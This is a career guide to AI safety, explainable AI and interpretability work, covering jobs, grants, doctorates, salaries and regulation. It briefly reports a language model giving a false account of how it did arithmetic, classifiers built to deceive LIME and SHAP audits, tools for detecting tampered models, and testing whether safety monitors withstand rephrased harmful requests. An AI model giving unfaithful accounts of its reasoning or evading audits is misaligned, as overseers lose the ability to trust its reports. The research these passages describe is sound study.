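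If these measures take effect, evaluators will need many more people. For example, if METR placed four staff in each of two companies, it would use about a quarter of its estimated 2025 workforce and have to replace them or drop other projects. Auditors would need engineers to rerun a company's tests, researchers to judge whether the tests could have missed something, security staff to protect confidential models, and managers, who are already scarce.

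An auditor that depends on fees from the company it examines may hesitate to criticize that company for fear of losing the contract, and an evaluator who works in the company's office can lose access. Applicants for these jobs should ask whether the auditor can publish without the company's approval and whether the company can replace it after a bad report.

So far, regulation is most clearly linked to jobs in Brussels, where the Commission's 2027 posts exist to enforce the AI Act. Applicants cannot tell from a company's promise of embedded evaluators how many people an evaluation organisation will hire, or when. They can look for this work in the job listings of METR, Apollo and similar organisations, where it may be called evaluation or research engineering.

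### Founding an organisation

Some researchers create their own jobs. Ryan Kidd of MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) that the field gives researchers and prolific writers too much status compared with founders and field-builders. He thinks this drives away potential founders and slows the field's growth. A good founder helps other people get more done, so losing one may hurt the field more than losing a good researcher.

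Kidd admits that many of his claims lack solid evidence and that he has a conflict of interest, because he runs such an organisation himself. MATS also benefits when there are more employers for its alumni. But 80,000 Hours reports the same shortage of founders, and new organisations create jobs.

One reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* agreed that more people should start organisations but thought the post's arguments were weak. The reader pointed out that the field's most obvious founders are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably Google DeepMind. The reader also said that founders of the best organisations tended to write a lot and think deeply about the problem. If so, writing and founding are not really competing careers.

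Safety start-ups could also do harm. People worried about AI risk helped to start companies that now race to build more powerful models. Kidd thinks that most safety start-ups could do little damage by comparison, because so many people are already pushing AI forward. He makes exceptions for new frontier companies and for advocacy groups that turn people against AI safety. His view seems right for a small testing company, but founders can change their plans once investors expect growth. A new organisation can also do less visible harm by hiring a manager whom an existing team badly needed.

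A prospective founder can reduce these risks by starting small:

1. Find a problem that existing teams want solved but have no time for, and ask several of them whether they would use the result.
2. Do a first version in a few months, ideally with the person who might become a co-founder, and publish it.
3. Decide between a non-profit and a company by asking who would pay. If only donors would, investors will eventually push the work in another direction.
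4. Approach several funders, and hire only when the money will cover the new person for a reasonable time.
5. Recruit somebody to handle management and operations before the founder's own research stops.

MATS points founders of companies to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that has asked for companies in explainable AI, and to Entrepreneur First, which runs an accelerator for defensive technology. Non-profit founders can try Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but they may have a harder search because, according to 80,000 Hours, funding is especially plentiful for companies. Donors also have their own preferences. Zvi, for example, gave low priority to training programmes, so it helps founders to find out what a particular funder likes before spending weeks on a proposal.

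### Working on a personal grant

Researchers can test an idea without founding an organization. MATS lists Coefficient Giving, the Transformative AI Fund, Manifund, Founders Pledge, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute as possible funders of independent research or of time to learn new skills. Applicants typically describe their question, plan and budget, and give evidence that they can do the work. A short pilot experiment makes the plan much more credible.

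Grant sizes depend on the project. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million in total. That is an average of at most £450,000 each, enough for a small team for a year or more. One person needs far less. Matching the institute's lowest salary for six months would take £32,500, plus about £5,800 to replace its pension contribution. The grant would also need to cover computing, travel and a desk, and the applicant should check how it will be taxed.

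Short grants can harm the research they pay for. Zvi argues that people who must repeatedly justify themselves to funders become less productive and choose projects that are easy to explain over ambitious ones. With a six-month grant, a researcher may have to write the next application after three or four months, before the main experiment has worked. Zvi would prefer that donors give trusted people money without conditions, as his own anonymous supporters do. This is attractive for someone with a track record, but donors do not yet have much reason to trust a beginner.

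Another problem for beginners is that a grant may not come with a supervisor. Someone working alone can spend months on a question that an experienced colleague would have quickly rejected, and may finish without a reference from a respected colleague. Finding a mentor before applying and including regular meetings in the plan can help with both. Effective Thesis helps independent researchers find mentors, and a desk at FAR Labs in Berkeley or LISA in London puts them near people who may notice mistakes early.

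## Jobs in explainable AI and interpretability

Two communities work on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, and they mostly recruit separately. The first grew out of the need to justify decisions to users and regulators. Its members work for banks, insurers, medical companies, public bodies and universities. The second studies the internals of neural networks, the layers of simple calculations that make up most modern AI models. Its main employers are frontier AI companies, a few university groups and some young firms. Searching a jobs site for "explainable AI" will miss most of the second community's vacancies, and AI safety job boards seldom list the first's.

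### DARPA's programme

The US military paid for much of the first community's early research. DARPA, the military's research agency, planned its XAI programme in 2015, launched it in May 2017 and ended it in 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the goal as AI that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Suppose software recommends that an intelligence analyst investigate a shipment. Appropriate trust means she follows up a sound recommendation and notices a bad one, so an explanation that simply makes her more confident would be a failure.

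In DARPA's explainable AI programme, eleven teams built explainable models and interfaces, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The programme's budget was $17.4 million in fiscal 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019, with $26.1 million requested for 2020 (DARPA, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, 2019). These were large sums for the subject. One contractor, Charles River Analytics, won close to $8 million over four years (Daigle, *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, 2017), which is more than the Future of Life Institute's entire first round of grants.

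DARPA's researchers ran user studies with about 12,700 people, but a researcher guided only 1,900 of them through the experiment. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's summary from July 2021, reports that people preferred AI systems that gave explanations with their decisions over those that gave only decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need the help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could also make people do worse.

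The programme's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everybody. A doctor, for example, would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. The managers also found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction. Programmers who can design sound experiments with human participants therefore have an advantage. DARPA's teams put their software and papers in XAITK, a public toolkit that applicants can use to try the methods.

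Since 2018, many researchers in the first community have met at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency where computer scientists present alongside lawyers and social scientists. The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which began in 2023, focuses more on methods and their applications. Interpretability researchers more often publish at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, on company websites or on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Applicants can often tell which community a team belongs to from where its members publish.

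### What an attribution method computes

SHAP and LIME, the two attribution methods mentioned earlier, are everyday tools in the first community, and a small example shows how they work.

For example, a bank might use a model to score loan applications from 0 to 100 and approve those that score at least 55. A typical applicant scores 70, but one woman with a low income and a short credit history scores only 20. An analyst has to decide how much of the 50-point difference to attribute to her income and how much to her credit history. He first runs the model on all four combinations of her income or a typical income with her credit history or a typical one. The table shows these scores and those from a second model, which are used later.

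| Income | Credit history | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 70 | 70 |
| Low | Typical | 60 | 50 |
| Typical | Short | 50 | 40 |
| Low | Short | 20 | 20 |

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The analyst changes the typical applicant step by step into the refused one, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each step. In model A, reducing the income first lowers the score by 10 points (from 70 to 60). Reducing it after shortening the history lowers the score by 30 points (from 50 to 20). The average is 20, so SHAP attributes 20 points to low income. Shortening the history lowers the score by 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, which averages 30. The two shares add up to the full 50-point drop.

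Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software usually estimates the averages or uses shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

LIME instead creates slightly altered versions of the application, gives the most weight to those closest to the original, and fits a simple formula to the model's scores. If each altered input halves a version's weight, LIME attributes about 23 points to low income and about 33 to the short history. These numbers differ from SHAP's because the two methods measure slightly different things about the same model.

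The analyst can't tell from either answer how the model reached its score. In model B, a low income lowers the score by 20 points and a short history lowers it by 30, whatever the other input is. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for both models, and the bank would send the applicant the same letter. But if she waits until her credit history is typical and applies again, the bank approves the loan under model A, which scores her at 60, and refuses it again under model B, which scores her at 50.

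The result also depends on whom the analyst compares her with. If that person has the same low income but a typical history, model A's difference is 40 points. All 40 are now attributed to her history and none to her income, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

### Finding a step that the input doesn't contain

Interpretability researchers try to find the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. An attribution method could show that the words "Dallas" and "capital" influenced the answer, but not whether the model had first identified the state, because the word "Texas" did not appear in the question.

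The researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how these features influenced each other. Features for Texas came between those for Dallas and those for Austin. To test whether this step mattered, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California's instead, and the model then answered Sacramento.

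This is much better evidence about the model's reasoning than a list of influential words, but it took far more work and covers only one question. The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in may not work exactly like the original. In its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic calls this line of work a stepping stone towards understanding neural networks.

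Another result from the same study is a warning to the first community. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Inside the model, however, one path had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. A company that asks a language model to explain its own decision may therefore give a customer a plausible but false explanation.

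### Jobs in regulated industries

In the first community, explaining models is usually one part of a job in testing, compliance or product development, so applicants need to search for several job titles.

| Employer | Typical titles | Skills to show |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Model validator, model risk analyst | Statistics, Python, critical report writing |
| Medical device companies | Machine learning scientist, clinical evaluation specialist | Medical data, study design, device regulation |
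| Insurers | Pricing data scientist, actuarial modeller | Regression, tree-based models, insurance mathematics |
| Public bodies | Data scientist, technology adviser | Checking other people's models, law, plain writing |
| Consultancies | Responsible AI consultant, AI assurance specialist | Model testing, several sets of rules, work with clients |
| Universities | Postdoctoral researcher, lecturer in human-computer interaction | User studies, statistics, published papers |

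Validating models at banks probably suits computer scientists who enjoy finding faults. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the central task "effective challenge". Validators need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to do so honestly, and enough influence to get it changed. They examine the model's assumptions and data, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and check whether it still works as customers and markets change. Banks also buy models from suppliers that may keep the code and data secret. SHAP and LIME are useful for these models because they can work with only the inputs and outputs.

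Medical companies need people who can test explanations on clinicians. In one DARPA project, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an algorithm that looks for collapsed lungs in scans. They showed radiologists examples of what the algorithm had learned, chosen to teach them why it had made a decision. Turek reports that the radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. This could help them anticipate its mistakes, but it does not show that patients got better diagnoses. A good candidate would recognize that difference and know how to design a study that tests whether the explanations improve diagnoses.

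Insurers use models to set prices and assess claims, and their data scientists often have to defend each factor in a model to actuaries and regulators. Someone who can build a simple model that predicts nearly as well as a complicated one may be more useful to an insurer than an expert in SHAP. Public bodies have fewer posts, though some, like the Bank of England, also do original research. Consultancies test models for organisations without their own specialists. Their staff see many models in a short time, but a project may end before they find out whether the client fixed anything.

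University researchers in human-computer interaction study whether people understand an explanation and make better decisions with it. They spend much of their time recruiting participants, obtaining ethical approval and analysing behaviour. A computer scientist from a machine learning group can do this work, but would benefit from finding a collaborator trained in psychology before running a first study.

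Pay varies with seniority and city at least as much as with explainability skills. New York and California require most employers to state a salary range in job advertisements, so applicants there can compare current offers quickly. In the British government, the AI Security Institute pays a technical allowance, so its salaries are a poor guide to those of ordinary data science posts.

### The laws and guidance behind the demand

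The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders in the United States to give people reasons when they refuse them credit, even if the lender uses a complicated algorithm. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a summary of a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), notes that the lender remains responsible even if another company supplied the model. It also describes an extension of the duty to more decisions about existing loans, such as reducing a customer's credit limit. A lender therefore needs somebody who can turn a score into accurate reasons for a particular customer's result.

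The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, has since amended other parts of the regulation that implements the Act, covering disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy disadvantages one group more than another. Refusal notices are not among the listed subjects, so this rule gives lenders no obvious reason to stop producing them. The rule is worth reading closely for analysts who test lending models for disparate impact, because it could affect how much of that work lenders commission.

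US guidance for banks on managing models has become weaker. Validators there worked for fifteen years with a document called SR 11-7, a name many people in the industry still use. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with guidance they do not treat as enforceable. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it leads to unlawful or unsafe practices. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

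The guidance also leaves out generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI. It still covers other machine learning models, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will repay. When a model's theoretical basis is hard to check, the regulators suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others as practical alternatives. The guidance therefore still supports explainability work, but a bank can choose the comparison instead.

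The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced plans to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Large banks still lose money when their models fail, so they have a reason to employ validators even without a strict rule. Small banks may now find it easier to do without validators.

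European demand is likely to grow, but later than employers expected. Under the AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for customers to interpret the output and use it properly. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing, and the later one to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Some employers will probably delay hiring until the deadline is closer, although a medical company that needs years to develop and test a device has less reason to wait.

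The AI Act's right to an explanation applies to decisions made with high-risk systems, so its practical effect may also depend on the new timetable. But lenders already have to follow the Court of Justice's ruling on automated credit checks, which rests on existing data protection law. The Act's simpler transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine, create work for lawyers and product designers but little for specialists in explaining models.

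### Interpretability groups and start-ups

Companies, donors and investors fund interpretability jobs because they think the research will make AI safer or more useful. No law requires a company to trace the features inside its language model, so the number of vacancies depends heavily on these funders' opinion of the research.

Most of the groups are small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 29 full-time equivalents at Goodfire, 12 in David Bau's university group, eight at Timaeus, and five each at Tilde and in Max Tegmark's group. These are rough estimates, and Goodfire in particular may have grown since. Someone who wants to do this work outside a frontier company has perhaps a dozen places to try, and several of them may hire nobody in a given year.

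Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston studies how language models store and use information. It also leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets outside researchers run experiments inside large open models without owning the necessary computers. Students at universities with little computing power can use it for interpretability research. Transluce builds tools for inspecting models, so it has work for software engineers as well as scientists.

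According to Goodfire's *Research Scientist*, the San Francisco company has raised more than $200 million, and its founders did early research in the field at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of its scientists work directly with customers. One such post, Goodfire's *Forward Deployed Research Scientist, Life Sciences*, would suit a biologist or chemist who can also analyse a neural network. Goodfire's *Research Lead, Training* (2026) is for someone much more senior. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist* lists a Goodfire post in London that includes building practical tools as well as studying models.

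Anthropic hires engineers and scientists for its interpretability team. Engineers applying for the *Research Engineer, Interpretability* post need roughly five to ten years or more of software experience, but no research experience. They might build a tool that extracts a model's activations, or a system that collects and shuffles petabytes of them. Scientists need a strong research record in any field and some previous interpretability work, and the team expects them to write code too.

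The table gives advertised yearly salaries. Anthropic's and Goodfire's San Francisco posts also offer equity or the chance of it.

| Employer | Post | Location | Yearly salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research engineer, interpretability | San Francisco | $315,000–$560,000 |
| Anthropic | Research scientist, interpretability | San Francisco | $315,000–$560,000 |
| Goodfire | Research scientist | San Francisco | $200,000–$400,000 |
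| Goodfire | Research scientist, life sciences customers | San Francisco | $220,000–$315,000 |
| Goodfire | Research lead, training | San Francisco | $400,000–$600,000 |
| Goodfire | Research scientist | London | £150,000–£300,000 |

Anthropic advertised its pay range for the scientist in January 2026 and for the engineer in April. Goodfire's range for the research lead dates from July, but its other ranges are older or undated, so applicants should check them. They should also confirm the location, because in July 2026 Goodfire's *Careers* page listed every role as five days a week in the San Francisco office, which conflicts with the London advertisement. Anthropic will consider remote work for exceptional candidates.

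These salaries are far above what most universities can offer, but the ranges are wide and a beginner should not expect the upper half.

### Does either kind of explanation help?

Critics of XAI worry that it makes people feel informed without helping them. DARPA's results partly support this worry. People preferred systems with explanations, but the explanations improved their work only under certain conditions. A company that measures customer satisfaction could therefore conclude that its explanations work when they have only made customers more comfortable.

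Explanations can also hide a model's faults. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used race or gender to decide real cases but didn't discriminate on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate to test a model. The tools then often attributed discriminatory decisions to harmless features. A regulator therefore can't rely on an attribution supplied by a company that has something to hide. These classifiers were built to deceive, though, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary lenders' explanations are usually false.

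Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly, because an explanation of a complicated model is an approximation and may be wrong. Her argument is strongest for tables of data about income, debts or past illnesses, where simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. It is weaker for scans and language, where neural networks have a much clearer advantage. A job seeker who can build both kinds of model, and measure what an employer would lose by choosing the simple one, doesn't have to take sides in advance.

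Another complaint is that companies produce explanations only to satisfy the law. The two models in the loan example show how this could happen. The bank can give the applicant accurate reasons and still leave her unable to tell whether a longer credit history would get her the loan. Even a limited explanation has some value, though, because if the bank cites an unpaid debt that she never had, she can challenge it. That would be much harder if the bank had told her nothing.

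XAI has also been useful to engineers, in ways that don't depend on customers reading the explanations. Turek describes a method from the University of California, Berkeley, that checks whether an image classifier uses the right evidence and corrects some of its mistakes. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Another DARPA project gave people a tool for finding classifiers that an attacker had tampered with during training. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems alone.

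Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, can learn a great deal about a model without making anybody safer. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes based on sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding tools that failed to detect race in the mortgage study, did worse than simple probes at recognising harmful intent in users' requests. The team then gave the tools a lower priority. The result is damaging because the comparison was fair and practical, and a company has little reason to pay for an elaborate method when a cheaper one works better.

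However, the result concerned one family of tools. Probes, which Google DeepMind already uses in Gemini, are also an interpretability method. Anthropic says in a job advertisement that its interpretability research now contributes directly to safety audits of frontier models, with real deadlines. The advertisement is weak evidence that those audits catch problems other tests miss, but it suggests that the company wants results it can use soon. Researchers who hope for a complete account of a model can reply that early microscopes also revealed more than doctors could use. They may be right, but applicants can't infer from this how long employers will keep funding such work.

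Explanations seem most clearly useful when someone has compared them with a simpler alternative and found that they catch more errors. Applicants to either community can ask interviewers when an explanation last changed what the team did. A validator at a bank might describe a model that the bank withdrew, and an interpretability researcher might describe a flaw that ordinary evaluations had missed. If nobody can think of an example, the job may consist mainly of producing documents or visualizations that the team doesn't act on.

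### Moving from one community to the other

The explainable AI and interpretability communities have never been completely separate, although many newcomers to interpretability have probably never read a DARPA report. DARPA's programme explored network dissection, a method for finding which concepts individual parts of an image model respond to, which David Bau had helped invent at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His current work on language models looks like a natural continuation of that research.

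XAI specialists already know that a convincing explanation can be wrong, which is valuable in interpretability, but they usually lack experience with the internals of language models. To gain it, they could take a small open model, use a probe to find a signal in its activations, and then change the signal to see whether the output changes as predicted. Comparing the results with those of a simple attribution method would make the project more informative, and their background prepares them unusually well to do this. At least one employer, Goodfire, counts previous work on "model internals, explainability, or interpretability" as an advantage in an engineering advertisement.

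Safety fellowships may expect applicants to change their motivation as well as their methods. MATS looks for applicants who are committed to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and already know the main arguments about them. An applicant who has worked on fair lending should explain why she wants to work on these risks, and choose a mentor whose research uses her skills. She does not need to apologise for her earlier work or abandon it.

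Interpretability researchers who move into explainable AI need more knowledge of a particular industry. At a bank, they will have to work with ordinary statistical models as well as neural networks, and learn what happens when a borrower disputes a decision. For medical work, they need to understand clinical studies and device approval. They may also have to write for readers who don't care how a feature works and only want to know whether they can rely on the result.

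The new American guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which could help interpretability researchers find work at banks. Banks are still responsible for the systems they use, and the Federal Reserve still expects them to choose suitable controls for these systems. A validator trained on credit scores may know little about testing a language model that summarises complaints or drafts loan decisions. Someone from an interpretability team can offer that experience, provided they also learn to use cheaper tests and recommend them when they work better.

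## Whether to take a doctorate

Leike's 2016 reading list treated a doctorate as the normal way into AI safety, but many employers in the field now consider people without one. A doctorate still helps in some careers, though it takes about five years and costs a computer scientist a lot of income.

### Which jobs ask for one

Professors need a doctorate. Outside universities, even strict employers usually accept equivalent experience, though applicants have to persuade them that it counts. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) is open to people with a doctorate or equivalent experience, provided they also have six years' experience in machine learning and at least one published paper. The company's less senior *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety, DeepMind* post has the same degree requirement. The Alan Turing Institute asks for a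 doctorate or comparable professional experience for a research job that can involve interpretability and explainability.

Engineers need less formal education. Google DeepMind requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience for its *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), though it prefers a master's or a doctorate. Anthropic sets a similar minimum even for research scientists in interpretability. It would also accept a bachelor's degree for their managers, according to *Research Manager, Interpretability*, an invitation to register interest in future vacancies.

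The AI Security Institute listed no degree requirement when it recruited for its model transparency team in June 2026. It wanted a record of good work, and counted blog posts as well as papers. It listed no degree requirement for its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post either, but many people with the necessary mix of machine learning and biology will have acquired it during a doctorate.

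Training programmes also take people without doctorates. In the winter 2023–24 cohort at MATS, 48% of the 63 participants were still studying for a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree, and another 17% had a master's as their highest degree.

The vast majority of research leads have doctorates, according to 80,000 Hours, although some contributors become leads without one. The heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees, according to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a post by someone who left a German doctoral programme.

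### What a doctorate teaches

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan make the fullest case for a doctorate in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. The post mainly gives the opinion of Adam Gleave, who enjoyed his own doctorate. He recommends one to people who want to lead research, but thinks engineers learn faster on a good company team.

A research lead has to judge which ideas will work. Testing one idea can easily take six months, while an experienced supervisor can often judge it in a single meeting. A student who brings one idea a week could learn from dozens of judgements a year instead of two. Gleave advises students to predict what other professors, postdocs and senior students will say as well, because each judges ideas differently.

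Students also learn more ordinary habits, such as comparing a new method with a simple baseline, repeating experiments with several random seeds, and reporting how uncertain the results are. Gleave says these steps are often missing from safety research by people who have neither a doctorate nor a close mentor. Doctoral students also learn to write papers that other machine learning researchers will read.

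*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives a much less favorable account. A student may see the supervisor once a week, while company teams usually offer more frequent contact with colleagues. The supervisor may not know the topic well, and the student might wait a year or more to learn whether a project has succeeded. Both accounts are plausible because the value of a doctorate depends heavily on the supervisor.

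One of Gleave's readers objected that some university groups teach students to use bad methods and write obscurely on purpose, and even encourage fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such groups, but said most people he had seen work under flawed supervisors became fine researchers anyway. He conceded that this might be partly because of whom the programmes admitted. The same doubt applies to the number of research leads with doctorates, since many of them might have done well without the degree.

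### Five years of pay

An engineer with three years' experience could apply for the research engineer job on Google DeepMind's safety team in California or New York. In July 2026 the company offered a salary of $174,000 to $253,000, a target bonus of 15%, and equity. The comparison below uses the bottom of that range, with no pay rises. It assumes that a university would cover the same person's fees and pay a stipend of $45,000 a year, though actual stipends vary a good deal.

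| | Funded doctorate | Engineering post |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly stipend or salary | $45,000 | $174,000 |
| Yearly bonus | None | $26,100 |
| Total over five years, before tax | $225,000 | $1,000,500 |

The doctorate costs this engineer about $775,000, even without counting equity. Paid summer internships would reduce that cost, and missed promotions at the company would increase it. A new graduate would give up less, because the Google DeepMind job requires experience they don't have yet.

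Higher pay after graduation is unlikely to make up the difference soon. Google DeepMind's June advertisement for the senior scientist post lists a starting salary of $262,000 and a 25% target bonus. Someone who went straight into that job would earn $127,400 a year more than the engineer and would need just over six years to catch up. This estimate is generous, since few new graduates have the six years' experience the job requires, and the engineer would probably have had a pay rise by then.

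Doing a doctorate means giving up less pay in Britain. The AI Security Institute expected to pay most recruits to its model transparency team at least £85,000 a year. Over five years, a recruit on £85,000 would earn £320,000 more than a doctoral student on an assumed stipend of £21,000 a year.

These sums are hard to justify by future earnings, particularly for anyone who hopes to stay in a university, where salaries are generally lower than in industry. The better financial argument for a doctorate is that, unlike a short personal grant, it offers several years of stable funding for a person's own research.

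Doctoral students often work alone on problems that may have no solution, and many have mental health problems during the degree. Gleave thinks that some of this strain comes from open-ended research itself, and that independent researchers may suffer just as much. Someone at high risk of such problems should consider a more structured job, or at least choose a programme with that risk in mind.

Universities also have less computing power than companies and no access to the internals of the best closed models. Students can often show that an idea works on a small model, but somebody with a larger budget then has to try it on a big one. These limits matter less for interpretability, theory and benchmark design.

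### Does rapid AI progress make five years too long?

Gleave thinks a doctorate looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within five years. If it takes ten years, someone who becomes a research lead after a doctorate would still have about five years to contribute. A reader pointed out that people who expect such AI "within ten years" should also allow for it arriving next year, when a student would have barely started.

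Another reader replied that research does not have to be useful in every possible future. If a doctorate tripled the quality of someone's work, five years of work afterwards could be worth more than ten years without the degree. The argument depends on the size of that improvement, the value of the work done during the doctorate, and how many years the person has. If the work done during a five-year doctorate is worth nothing, a tripling makes up for the lost time only if the person has more than seven and a half years, including the doctorate. If that work is half as valuable as what they would have done elsewhere, the threshold falls to six and a quarter years. If the doctorate improves later work by only half, and the work done during it is worth nothing, the threshold rises to 15 years. Nobody has measured how much a doctorate improves later work.

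80,000 Hours advises people to worry more about whether a particular doctorate suits them than about when powerful AI will arrive. Forecasts are very uncertain, and a student with a good mentor may do research as useful as a beginner's work elsewhere. This advice is sensible if powerful AI could be decades away, but less so for somebody who expects it within a few years. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* concedes that if timelines are very short, something like today's best models will probably lead to AGI, and those models are harder to study at a university. It also warns against starting a doctorate before checking whether one can get a safety job directly.

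Research judgement may keep its value even if AI agents take over most experiments. Anthropic's automated researchers did about as well without a starting idea from an experienced person, but people still had to choose what to measure. A student who learns to design sound tests is therefore probably safer than one who spends five years improving a single training method. In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, Bhalgat warns that a large new model could make a thesis obsolete halfway through, and suggests working on problems that stay relevant, such as evaluation and safety.

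Students can also leave. In the American comparison, leaving after two years reduces the lost pay from about $775,000 to $310,000. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* treats an offer as something applicants can decline if something better comes up before the autumn. However, leaving may upset a supervisor, and many students find it hard because it feels like failure. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* recommends that students plan, before they start, to review the choice later. Its author did so, and left after becoming unhappy and unproductive. Setting a date, perhaps at the end of the second year, would make the review harder to put off.

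A good job offer in safety research is usually a better choice than a doctorate. A doctorate makes the most sense for someone who wants to choose research directions, has found an excellent supervisor, and has no comparable job offer. Gleave suggests applying for both jobs and doctoral programs, because the best option on one path is usually much better than an average option on the other.

### University groups and supervisors

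The University of California, Berkeley, has historically had the most people working on existential risk from AI and is home to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Boston and Toronto are also good places to look. In Boston, David Bau's interpretability group is at Northeastern University, and Harvard has an active student safety community. In explainable AI, a student who wants to build understandable models could consider Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke, while someone more interested in how people use explanations could look for a supervisor in human-computer interaction.

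British doctoral training centres admit students in yearly groups and train them together. A reader of *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommended several in late 2024:

- King's College London, for safe and trusted AI
- Edinburgh, for responsible and trustworthy language technology
- Oxford, for the fundamentals of AI, with a separate centre for statistics and machine learning
- Bristol, for "practice-oriented intelligence"

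The same reader put their acceptance rate at about 10%. Britain's research funders have begun to call such centres "doctoral focal awards", so applicants should search for both names and check that a centre is still admitting students.

The supervisor matters more than the university's name. Arkose, an AI safety organisation, keeps a database of professors that applicants can filter for doctoral openings. Before accepting an offer, applicants should speak to the supervisor's current and former students. They could ask how often the supervisor meets students, whether students can pursue their own ideas, and what happened the last time a result failed to replicate. A professor hiring for a particular grant may already have chosen the thesis topic, and the freedom to choose a topic is one of the main reasons to do a doctorate.

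Professors receive many emails from strangers. 80,000 Hours suggests getting an introduction from a teacher or writing a message that mentions the professor's papers and the applicant's own code. Doctoral students and postdocs are more likely to answer and may supervise a first project.

### Admission and funding

To get into one of the top 20 machine learning programmes, applicants probably need to be first author of a workshop paper and third author of a paper at a major conference, according to 80,000 Hours. They also need references from researchers who know their work. Some people spend a year or two as research assistants to get these papers and references. A master's degree can help if it includes a lot of research, but most master's degrees in machine learning prepare students for industry.

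Many American application deadlines fall in early or mid-December, for courses that start the following autumn. Application fees were around $80 each in 2024. Applying may take from a few days to several weeks of full-time work, and the references usually take longest. Applicants should ask three people for references early, and remind each one in writing of specific things they did together. The statement of purpose explains the applicant's interests, past research and preferred supervisors. Reusing it for several universities takes little extra time, but applicants should write a separate version for a favourite programme.

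In Britain, the supervisor's opinion largely decides who gets a doctoral place funded by that supervisor's grant, while training centres may give more weight to grades. Many American computer science departments admit students first and let them choose a supervisor later.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* advises against taking any doctorate without funding. In much of the field, funding comes from the university or the supervisor's grant. A scholarship for safety research gives students more freedom to choose a topic, and telling a professor about it can make the professor more willing to take them on. Applicants can check whether Coefficient Giving still offers its fellowships for machine learning students. General scholarships can also pay for safety research. Martingale Foundation's *Welcoming the 2025 Martingale Scholars* (2025) announced more than 60 offers for master's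 degrees and doctorates in mathematics, statistics and AI at its partner universities.

### Turning an ordinary thesis towards safety

Most machine learning supervisors do not specialise in safety, but many of their subjects are related to it. 80,000 Hours mentions interpretability, backdoors and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). For example, a student in a group that studies how noise affects image classifiers could test whether a safety monitor still works when users phrase harmful requests in unusual ways. The supervisor would recognise the problem and could judge the methods.

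Gleave thinks students can spend the first year or so on other people's projects, even ones unrelated to safety, while they learn to run and write up experiments. In the meantime, they should read safety research and turn their best ideas into proposals of one or two pages. They can ask safety researchers whether a result would matter and other machine learning researchers whether the project is feasible. Later, they should move to their own ideas, and then try to connect them into a larger research agenda.

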